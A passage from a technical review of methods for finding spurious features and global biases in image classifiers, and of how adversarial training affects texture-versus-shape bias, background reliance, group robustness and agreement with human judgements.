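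Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each used Barlow on two groups of images. All could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could do so for both. One noticed that the network was using what looked like a hair detector to recognise seat belts. They most often proposed collecting more data as a remedy. But the network they debugged was itself the robust ResNet-50, so the study does not show how well Barlow works for engineers with a standard network.

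Barlow can also miss spurious features that appear in nearly every image of a class. It looks for features that predict errors, and features this common cause almost none. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) point out that if a network used the background to classify every image correctly, Barlow would find nothing.

### Fewer features per class

Another approach is to look directly at the weights of the final layer. In an ordinary ResNet-50, all 2,048 features contribute to every class, which is far too many for a person to check. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, keep the features but replace the final layer with one in which most weights are exactly zero. They fit the new weights β with an added penalty called the elastic net:

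λ [ ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ]

The second term, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features. With 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2% for a standard network and from 61.2% to 60.0% for a robust one.

Inspecting only the original layer's ten largest weights for each class is misleading, because the network can also classify many images using the other features. A standard network was 58.5% accurate with only those ten features and 55.2% accurate with only the others. With the sparse layer, the corresponding figures were 69.8% and 10.8%.

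To test whether people understood the sparse layer better, Wong and colleagues showed online workers five features that a network used for a class, without naming the class. The workers then chose which of three photographs the network would rate as the best match. They were correct 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the original layer, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

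Wong and colleagues also asked workers what the images that strongly activated a feature had in common, and whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. The researchers found an association between chain-link fences and the class "ballplayer". When they edited a fence into other photographs, the sparse network changed its label to "ballplayer". Adding water similarly changed the label to "snorkel".

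Such edits always need repeating on the original network, because the sparse layer is a new classifier with its own biases. Wong and colleagues report that their edits fooled the original layer only in some cases. They fitted sparse layers to standard networks as well as robust ones, so Singla and Feizi's claim that the method cannot analyse standard networks at all seems too strong. However, Wong and colleagues did rely on robust networks for the feature visualisations in the main paper.

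### Spurious features behind correct predictions

Singla and Feizi designed a procedure to find spurious features even when the network makes no errors. They average each feature's value over the images that a robust ResNet-50 assigns to a class, then multiply that average by the feature's weight for the class. People examine only the five features with the largest products, which contribute most to the prediction.

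They applied this to 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs. For each pair, five online workers looked at five images, with heatmaps and feature attacks, and said whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) defines a spurious feature as one that at least three workers judged to be a separate object or the background. The workers judged 160 features spurious, in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious.

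Singla and Feizi then extended these judgements to more images without more labelling. For each pair, they took the 65 training images of the class in which the feature was strongest, and used the heatmaps to mark the region. To check that the feature still corresponded to the same thing in the lowest-ranked of these images, they showed workers the top five and the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images.

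They used it to test a standard ResNet-50 by adding noise to one region at a time. The network was 95.4% accurate on the class "drake" (a male duck). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on the bird itself, including its head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. An ordinary robustness test misses features that are spurious but survive small perturbations.

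In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some region of the object. This criterion is lenient because it allows comparing the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging region of the object. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects.

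Wang and colleagues extended the procedure to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. They also replaced the added noise with a comparison between real photographs. To compute an image's "spuriosity" score, they measured how many standard deviations each spurious feature of its class lies above the class mean, then averaged these values. If an otter photograph is 2 standard deviations above the mean on one water feature and 1 above on another, its score is 1.5.

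Sorting the photographs of otters by this score puts swimming otters at one end and otters on land at the other. The "spurious gap" is the difference in accuracy between the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring validation images of a class. Wang and colleagues measured it for 89 models and found that all were less accurate without the spurious features, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. One of the features behind these gaps was human hands in photographs of rhinoceros beetles.

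The gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes, so the spurious feature lowered the models' accuracy there. Average accuracy was 54 points lower on the highest-scoring photographs of car wheels, which showed most of a car, than on the lowest-scoring ones. Many such cases are labelling problems rather than biases. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-scoring images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-scoring ones.

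The sorted images can also be used to narrow the gap with little retraining. Wang and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five models, using the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes. The gap narrowed by 10 to 20 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random images from the same classes did not close the gap.

Researchers can reuse robust ImageNet features on a new dataset by fitting only a new final layer, which takes minutes, instead of training a robust network from scratch. Wang and colleagues did this for Waterbirds, a standard test set for background bias, and found features that respond only to the land or water behind the birds. On a set of celebrity portraits, they found a link between skin colour and predicted hair colour. Singla and Feizi had warned that heatmaps might not expose attributes such as race, which have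 no particular location in an image. In the portraits, the heatmaps highlighted faces instead of hair, but a person still had to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked images to see why.

### Photographs of the feature without the object

A network may use a background as a harmless clue, as people do. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful only if it is enough to produce the class label without the object. Their standard example is a bird feeder, which causes networks to predict "hummingbird" even when the picture contains no hummingbird.

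They search for combinations of features instead of single ones. For each class, they multiply every feature of a robust network by its weight for the class, and run a principal component analysis on the training images, which finds the directions in which the weighted features vary most. The class score then splits into one contribution α_l per component, plus a constant:

score_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

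For each of the 128 components with the largest variance, they start from a plain grey image and change it, within an ℓ2 budget of 30, to maximise that component's contribution. They keep the ten resulting images that the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence. Because each image starts out grey, it ends up containing only what increases the component's contribution. If an image for a bird class shows a feeder but no bird, the feature is probably harmful.

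A researcher then inspected ten components for each class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. A component counted as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five strongest training images all contained that other thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. A second person checked the 337 selected components and removed those they disagreed with, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Because only two people judged the components, the list depends more on individual opinion than Salient ImageNet, which used workers' votes, but the next test does not depend on opinion in the same way.

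Neuhaus and colleagues chose 100 of the features and collected 75 real photographs of each without the object. They called the set Spurious ImageNet. Networks labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They also labelled pictures of graffiti "freight car" and pictures of eucalyptus leaves "koala". The feeder was fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%, so a feature can cause a bias without appearing in most of the images.

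They measure the bias with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network gives a higher probability of "hummingbird" to an image of a hummingbird than to an image of a feeder without one. A network that ignored feeders would score close to 1.

They also propose SpuFix, a correction that needs no retraining. Whenever a spurious component adds to the class score, SpuFix subtracts that contribution. Suppose an image of an empty feeder scores 12 for "hummingbird", 5 of which comes from the feeder component, and 9 for another class. SpuFix lowers the hummingbird score to 7, so the label changes. On the robust network where the team had found the components, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%.

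To correct a different network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original component over the training images of the class. The table gives results for standard networks. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet in which some of the spurious objects, including bird feeders, have their own classes.

| Network | Training data | Accuracy | Average AUC | With SpuFix |
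|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

SpuFix helped every network in the table and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points, but most of the gains were small. Training on more data made a larger difference, as the two versions of ConvNeXt-L show. But classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly biased after training on the larger dataset.

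### Pasting one photograph into another

People cannot describe an ordinary adversarial perturbation, so it reveals little about a network. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) make attacks that people can describe. They change the internal values of an image generator rather than changing pixels directly, so the result tends to contain recognisable shapes and textures. In the most successful version, the generator produces a square patch that covers a sixteenth of the photograph.

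The attack looks for a change δ to the generator's internal values that minimises

average over x, t and l of [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target class) + penalty ]

where A inserts the patch into photograph x at position l after a random transformation t, C is the classifier and L is the loss. Because the average covers many photographs and positions, the patch has to work in all of them, like a universal perturbation. The penalty discourages fine-grained noise. Optional terms push the patch to look realistic and to resemble some class other than the target, since a patch that simply shows a fly would teach nobody why a network mistakes bees for flies.

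In one case, the target class was "fly" and the photographs showed bees. A patch made by changing pixels directly had no recognisable content, but the one from the generator showed coloured circles, which suggested that the network associates them with flies. Casper and colleagues tested this by pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network, a standard ResNet-50, had classified the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence. It classified the altered picture as a fly with 97% confidence.

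The paste test uses only natural images, so an invisible pattern in a generated patch cannot explain a changed label. A single success shows only that the association exists, and measuring the bias would require many pictures of bees and traffic lights. As a control, Casper and colleagues tried natural pictures of the target class as patches for a range of classes. These gave the target an average confidence of only 0.0024, so inserting a small picture does not normally change the label.

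Nobody has a complete list of a real network's biases, so it is hard to know how many a tool has missed. A 2023 benchmark avoided this problem by planting known bugs in networks and testing whether interpretability tools helped people find them. Many of the tools failed, which is a reason to treat the striking examples in this literature as evidence of what a method can find, but not of how reliably it does so.

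### From a robust model to a standard one

Barlow, Salient ImageNet, the spuriosity rankings and SpuFix take their features from a robust network, although engineers mostly deploy standard ones. The methods therefore depend on both kinds of network learning the same biases from the same data.

Wang and colleagues compared the spurious gaps of 89 models. Between pairs of models, the gaps for individual classes had an average correlation of 0.69. The gaps also varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matters far more than the training method. However, every model was tested on the same ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring photographs per class. If some of the low-scoring ones were hard to classify for another reason, such as a small or partly hidden object, the models would have similar gaps even if they didn't rely on the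 same feature.

The photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues collected are more convincing. Three standard networks and the robust one all labelled pictures of empty feeders as hummingbirds, and the difficulty of the images cannot explain why they chose the same wrong label. But the team selected images on which the networks agreed. To illustrate some of the features, they went through the 625 top-ranked candidates for each and kept only images without the object that all four networks still assigned to the class, which left between 77 and 179 per feature. For the final dataset, two of the four networks had to agree. The pictures therefore show that standard networks share these biases, but not how often a feeder alone is enough to mislead them.

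Barlow's results suggest that robust features describe the errors of a standard network less well than those of a robust one. Singla and colleagues counted the classes with at least one useful cluster, which had to have an error rate more than 10 points above the average for its group and contain over 20% of the errors. When the inspected network was robust, at least 78.7% of classes had such a cluster in every setting they tried. For standard networks, the figure was at least 59.6% in all settings but one, where it was 21.1%.

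This is expected because a robust network has learned to ignore features that small perturbations can reverse. Engineers therefore can't use it to find spurious features of that kind, such as the camera noise in the water-bird example, even though a standard network may rely on them. They can catch false alarms by testing each suspected bias on the standard network with noise, real photographs or pasted images, but they have no such check for biases they didn't find with the robust network.

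Simulation can test a standard network without an attack or a robust model. 3DB, a debugging framework that Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues published in 2021, uses photorealistic computer graphics to simulate scenes in which a tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same. This isolates the effect of the change better than comparing photographs that differ in many ways. Singla and Feizi object that such methods require people to think of the possible failures in advance. Few people would think to test whether a traffic light makes a network classify a bee as a fly. A robust network or a feature-level attack can suggest such a bias, and a simulation can then measure it.

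The newest classifiers in these experiments date from about 2023, so the results do not show which biases the image models of 2025 and 2026 have. Larger training sets alone are unlikely to have removed such biases. EVA-G, one of the largest models that Neuhaus and colleagues tested, was 89.8% accurate on ImageNet, but its average AUC of 0.919 was no better than that of much smaller networks trained on ImageNet-21k.

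## What adversarial training does to global biases, 2018–2026

Many tools for finding global biases take their features from adversarially trained networks, but those networks are not necessarily less biased. There are plausible arguments on both sides.

Adversarial training could, in theory, reduce bias by making a network stop relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Some of these patterns are spurious, like faint camera noise in photographs of water birds. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) describe earlier papers that went further and traced adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations. If those papers were right, removing the vulnerability should also remove much of the bias.

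The opposing argument is that a network that gives up some cues has to rely more on the rest. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training leaves the classifier with one strong feature that is right 95% of the time. This feature need not belong to the object. If it were the lake behind a bird, and the weak features were details of the plumage, the robust classifier would identify the bird by the lake.

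### Texture and shape

People recognise objects mainly by their shape, and many researchers assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) did the same. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images whose shape and texture point to different classes:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories, such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 images of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only images that all four of their test networks classified correctly.
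2. They combined the two sets with style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another. This gave 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.
3. People and networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories.

The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then redid every ImageNet image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the standard network on almost every kind of distorted image, which suggested that a preference for shape makes networks more robust in general.

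Adversarial training has a similar effect on shape bias. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) trained three networks with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and compared them with standard versions. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on altered photographs whose originals both versions classified correctly. Chen and colleagues scrambled each photograph by cutting it into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares, which destroys the overall shape but keeps the texture.

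| Network | Training | Shape bias | Scrambled | Black and white only | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 26.4% | 34.6% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 65.3% | 16.9% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 25.1% | 49.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 65.6% | 31.2% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 22.2% | 58.0% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 70.4% | 34.5% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

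The robust networks lost more accuracy than standard ones when shape was removed and less when texture was removed. Chen and colleagues say this held for all three kinds of texture-free image they tried, but on photographs repainted in random styles the robust GoogLeNet was slightly less accurate than the standard one, at 12.5% against 13.7%.

The shift probably occurs because fine texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which a small perturbation can overwrite, while changing an outline takes a larger perturbation. Chen and colleagues found that the robust AlexNet's first-layer filters were smoother and blocked pixel-level noise. They also found that units inside the robust networks responded more to simple textures and colours and less to whole objects. The networks' answers can follow shape more often without the networks representing objects as people do.

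Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested five ResNet-50s and found that shape bias rose with every increase in the strength of adversarial training.

The exact percentages depend on how the test images are made. According to *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), the texture also fills the background of the cue-conflict images, and a standard ResNet-50 chose texture less often as the background faded to white. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the supposed texture in some images still contains recognisable outlines. Scores for the same design also vary between studies. AlexNet, for example, had a shape bias of 42.9% in the original test and 26.4% in the later one. These problems do little to weaken the main result, because a rise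 of about 40 points on the same images is much larger than any of these discrepancies.

Training with random noise instead of worst-case attacks can also cause this shift. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that training a ResNet-50 with the random noise used for diffusion models raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%. Three text-to-image models used as classifiers had shape biases between 92% and 99%.

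Adversarial training therefore brings one global bias, the preference between texture and shape, closer to that of people. But texture is usually part of the object, so a network that comes to prefer shape does not necessarily rely less on spurious features.

### Backgrounds and the attacker's norm

Moayeri and colleagues studied spurious features directly, starting with a linear model that predicts a number Y. The core features determine Y, apart from some noise, and the spurious features are only correlated with the core ones. Ordinary training with unlimited data gives the spurious features a weight of zero. With θ for the weights and σ for the typical size of the error without an attack, they prove that the adversarial loss is

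L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

where c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁², or about 0.36. The term ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest that an attacker with budget ε can move the prediction. Training therefore balances accuracy against the size of the weights, and the attacker's norm determines how to measure that size.

A simple case shows why the norm matters. Suppose a spurious feature always equals a core feature in the training data. A weight of 1 on the core feature then gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each. If the spurious feature is instead always three times as large as the core feature, a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The table shows how far the attacker can move the prediction, as a multiple of ε.

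| Attacker's norm | Measure of the weights | Core feature only | Both features, equal scale | Spurious feature only, three times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, the attacker has to divide the budget between the two features, so a model that uses both is harder to attack. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so using both has no advantage. A spurious feature with a larger scale is harder to disturb under any of the three norms.

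Moayeri and colleagues simulated adversarial training on data with two core and three spurious features. In ℓ1 and ℓ2 training, the weight on the spurious features rose with the perturbation budget. In ℓ∞ training, it rose only after they increased the scale of the spurious features. When they then broke the correlation between the spurious features and the labels in the test data, models that could use all the features were consistently more vulnerable to the change than models restricted to the core features.

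The theorem assumes that data is unlimited and that features occupy separate parts of the input. The second assumption is reasonable for a bird and the lake behind it, but not for a spurious colour that covers the bird.

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way, using ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained adversarially on ImageNet with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks lose similar amounts of accuracy on clean images. At the largest budgets, ResNet-50 accuracy falls from 75.8% for the standard network to 56.1% with ℓ2 training and 54.5% with ℓ∞ training.

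One test used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random image. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, called the background gap, was larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten ℓ2 models but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. Random backgrounds removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

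They also used Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. They kept each network's features and trained a new final layer to separate land birds from water birds. Moving the birds to the wrong background reduced accuracy more in all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models than in the standard network. On both datasets, the gap generally grew with the perturbation budget.

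The evidence for ℓ2 training is therefore fairly strong, and tests on six other network designs gave consistent results. For ℓ∞ training, five and six out of ten are about what chance would give. Some wide ResNets trained with ℓ∞ attacks appeared to depend less on backgrounds than the standard version, which the theory does not explain. The ℓ∞ results matter because the best-known robustness scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use ℓ∞ budgets.

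Tests with noise showed a similar pattern. Moayeri and colleagues compared how much accuracy networks lose when noise covers the object and when it covers the background. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made networks relatively more sensitive to the background. On a version of Salient ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, only ℓ2 training did. They suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background look like that of another class, so the spurious features have a smaller scale. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale.

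The result on ObjectNet is harder to interpret. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that workers took in their own homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Adversarially trained networks lost a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than standard ones did, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to spurious features. But the workers also rotated the objects, and the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks lost 50% of their accuracy when an image was turned by 90 degrees. Sensitivity to rotation could therefore explain part of the loss on ObjectNet.

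Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs of spurious objects also misled their robust network more than they did the standard networks, but the robust network was already much less accurate.

### A spurious feature can raise robust accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether a spurious feature makes a network easier to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, to every value in one colour channel. In the most biased version, 95% of the images in five classes were tinted red and 95% in the other five were tinted green. They trained ResNet-18s in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same tints.

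Accuracy under attack rose as the link between tint and class grew stronger. The gain was up to four times the gain in clean accuracy. This makes sense because a small perturbation cannot remove a tint of 64 grey levels, so the tint still narrows the answer to five classes. A similar experiment with backgrounds in ImageNet-9 gave the same result.

A robust accuracy score can therefore rise because a network has become more biased, as long as the test images contain the same bias as the training images. This contradicts the general claim that spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability. Some may still cause it, such as the camera noise in the water-bird example, which would be easier to reverse than the tint.

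### Differences between classes and groups

An average can also hide differences in how well a network resists attacks on different kinds of images. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. For a group of images P and a distance τ, they measure

I_P(τ) = share of P that the network labels correctly and that lies further than τ from the decision boundary

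If I_P falls faster for one group than for the others as τ grows, an attacker can fool the network more easily on that group. Two groups can differ in this way even when the network is equally accurate on both.

Nanda and colleagues used attacks to estimate an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and randomised smoothing to estimate a lower bound. They tested five common network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of faces. They grouped all the images by class, and the faces also by gender or race. In 708 of 755 cases, two attacks gave the same result for whether a group was more or less robust than the rest.

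Nanda and colleagues used smoothing to measure robustness on UTKFace, where networks guess a person's age group from a photograph. Images labelled "black" and images of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust in every network. Images labelled "Asian" and images of children under 15 were more robust. In one example, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 changed the predicted age group of a black woman but not of a white man. They stress that guessing age from faces is a flawed task, which they used only to show that such differences exist.

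The differences in robustness came partly from the data, since some groups were less robust in every network, and partly from the networks, since the robustness of other groups varied from one network to another. Pretraining also contributed. Networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed differences between groups after one pass through UTKFace, while a network trained from scratch showed almost none at that point.

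All of these networks had ordinary training, so the study does not show whether adversarial training narrows or widens the differences. The min-max objective gives no reason to expect equal protection, because it minimises the average worst-case loss over all images. A method can lower that average by protecting the easy classes well and the hard ones badly. Nanda and colleagues reduced the differences more directly, by adding a penalty for them to the training loss.

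### Average-case robustness

Adversarial robustness depends on the worst input near an image, however rare such inputs are. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that this is the right measure for security but not for debugging. If a network mislabels 1% of the inputs around one image and 99% of those around another, an adversarial test counts both images as failures. The second is a much more serious problem for an engineer, because ordinary noise will usually trigger the error.

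They therefore measure the share of random nearby inputs that receive the same label as the original image:

p(x) = P( the label of x + noise = the label of x )

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each value. For a linear classifier with two classes, the probability that the noisy input keeps its predicted class is exactly Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance to the decision boundary and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, as in randomised smoothing.

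Suppose a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.5 from the boundary of such a classifier, so that an attacker with the usual ℓ2 budget can just reach it. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary. Yet p(x) is Φ(5), so only about three noisy copies in ten million change their label, because almost none of the noise points towards the boundary.

With more than two classes, the calculation has to avoid counting a noisy copy twice when it crosses two boundaries. Han and colleagues derive a formula that does this for linear classifiers, and apply it to deep networks by treating each network as approximately linear around each image. Sampling 10,000 noisy copies for each of 50 images took about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, while their more accurate approximation took six seconds.

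CIFAR-10 images with low average-case robustness tended to show an object of about the same colour as its background, while those with high robustness had bright colours and strong contrast. The network was also much more robust on frogs than on aeroplanes. In a similar test on photographs of clothing, robustness was lower for pullovers than for sandals. These networks did not have adversarial training.

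The argument for using average-case robustness to find fragile images and classes is convincing, but the measure would miss many global biases. Random noise does not remove a lake from an image, so a network that labels every bird on water a duck could score close to 100%. The measure also compares the network's label for each noisy image with its label for the original image, rather than with the correct label, so a confident mistake counts as robust.

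### Corrupted and naturally difficult photographs

Adversarial training had mixed effects on how well networks classified damaged photographs. It might be expected to help if it taught them to rely on what people see. Chen and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other common corruptions to ImageNet images. Among images that both the standard and adversarially trained versions of a network had classified correctly before corruption, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 38.8% for GoogLeNet and from 56.9% to 48.8% for ResNet-50. It raised accuracy from 35.1% to 44.9% for AlexNet, although Chen and colleagues write in the paper's text that robust networks did no better than standard ones.

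Moayeri and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their ResNets' accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly proportional to their accuracy on clean images, so the robust networks did worse mainly because they were less accurate on clean images. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more susceptible to random degradations. By contrast, Mouton and colleagues' robust networks did better than standard ones on corrupted medical images in four of five datasets. Adversarial training evidently helps with some corruptions, images and network designs but has no general benefit.

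These results also weaken the idea that shape bias makes a network robust. Networks trained on repainted photographs and adversarially trained networks both have a high shape bias, but only the first group did better on most distortions.

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, often because of misleading cues. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, including a group with adversarial training. Only models with a strong texture bias improved notably on ImageNet-A, and the best of these had a shape bias of 17%. Adversarial training pushes networks towards shape, so it seems unlikely to improve performance on these photographs.

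A preference for texture was not enough either, because the model with the strongest texture bias did 10.4% worse than the best one. Across all 48 models, accuracy under PGD was unrelated to accuracy on most of the other tests, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how a network will handle difficult photographs.

### Agreement with people on categories

Adversarial training constrains a network only near real images. To test what robust networks do elsewhere, Reznik and colleagues created the 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagree. For each picture, they gave one network a target class A and the other a different class B, from a list of eight that included lion, race car and golden retriever. A search program then adjusted 130 input values of an image generator to minimise

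−log(first network's probability of A) − log(second network's probability of B)

This is small only when each network is confident in its own class. The search used a generator trained on ImageNet instead of changing pixels directly, so the pictures contained object-like forms. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between A and B and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

People mostly agreed with each other. The majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while each of the four networks used to make the pictures predicted it about 50% of the time. A single network could have scored much higher. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them. The scores of about 50% therefore mean that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people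 than the others.

Ambiguous pictures do not explain the mismatch. The networks matched people 45% to 55% of the time when all ten people chose the same class, and 48% to 53% of the time when people said they were certain. A second measure, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to confident answers, was above chance for the two convolutional networks, at 0.10 and 0.15, but not for the two transformers.

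The four networks did better on pictures made to divide other networks, matching people 65% to 72% of the time. Many of the disagreements were therefore specific to the network under attack. The 17 other robust networks matched people 61% to 73% of the time, and a pair of them agreed with each other about as often as one of them agreed with a person. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly more often.

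Reznik and colleagues conclude that adversarially robust networks do not necessarily categorise images as people do, and their results support this. The study included no standard networks for comparison, so it does not show that adversarial training makes categorisation less human-like. In a 2020 study they cite, which used MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one.
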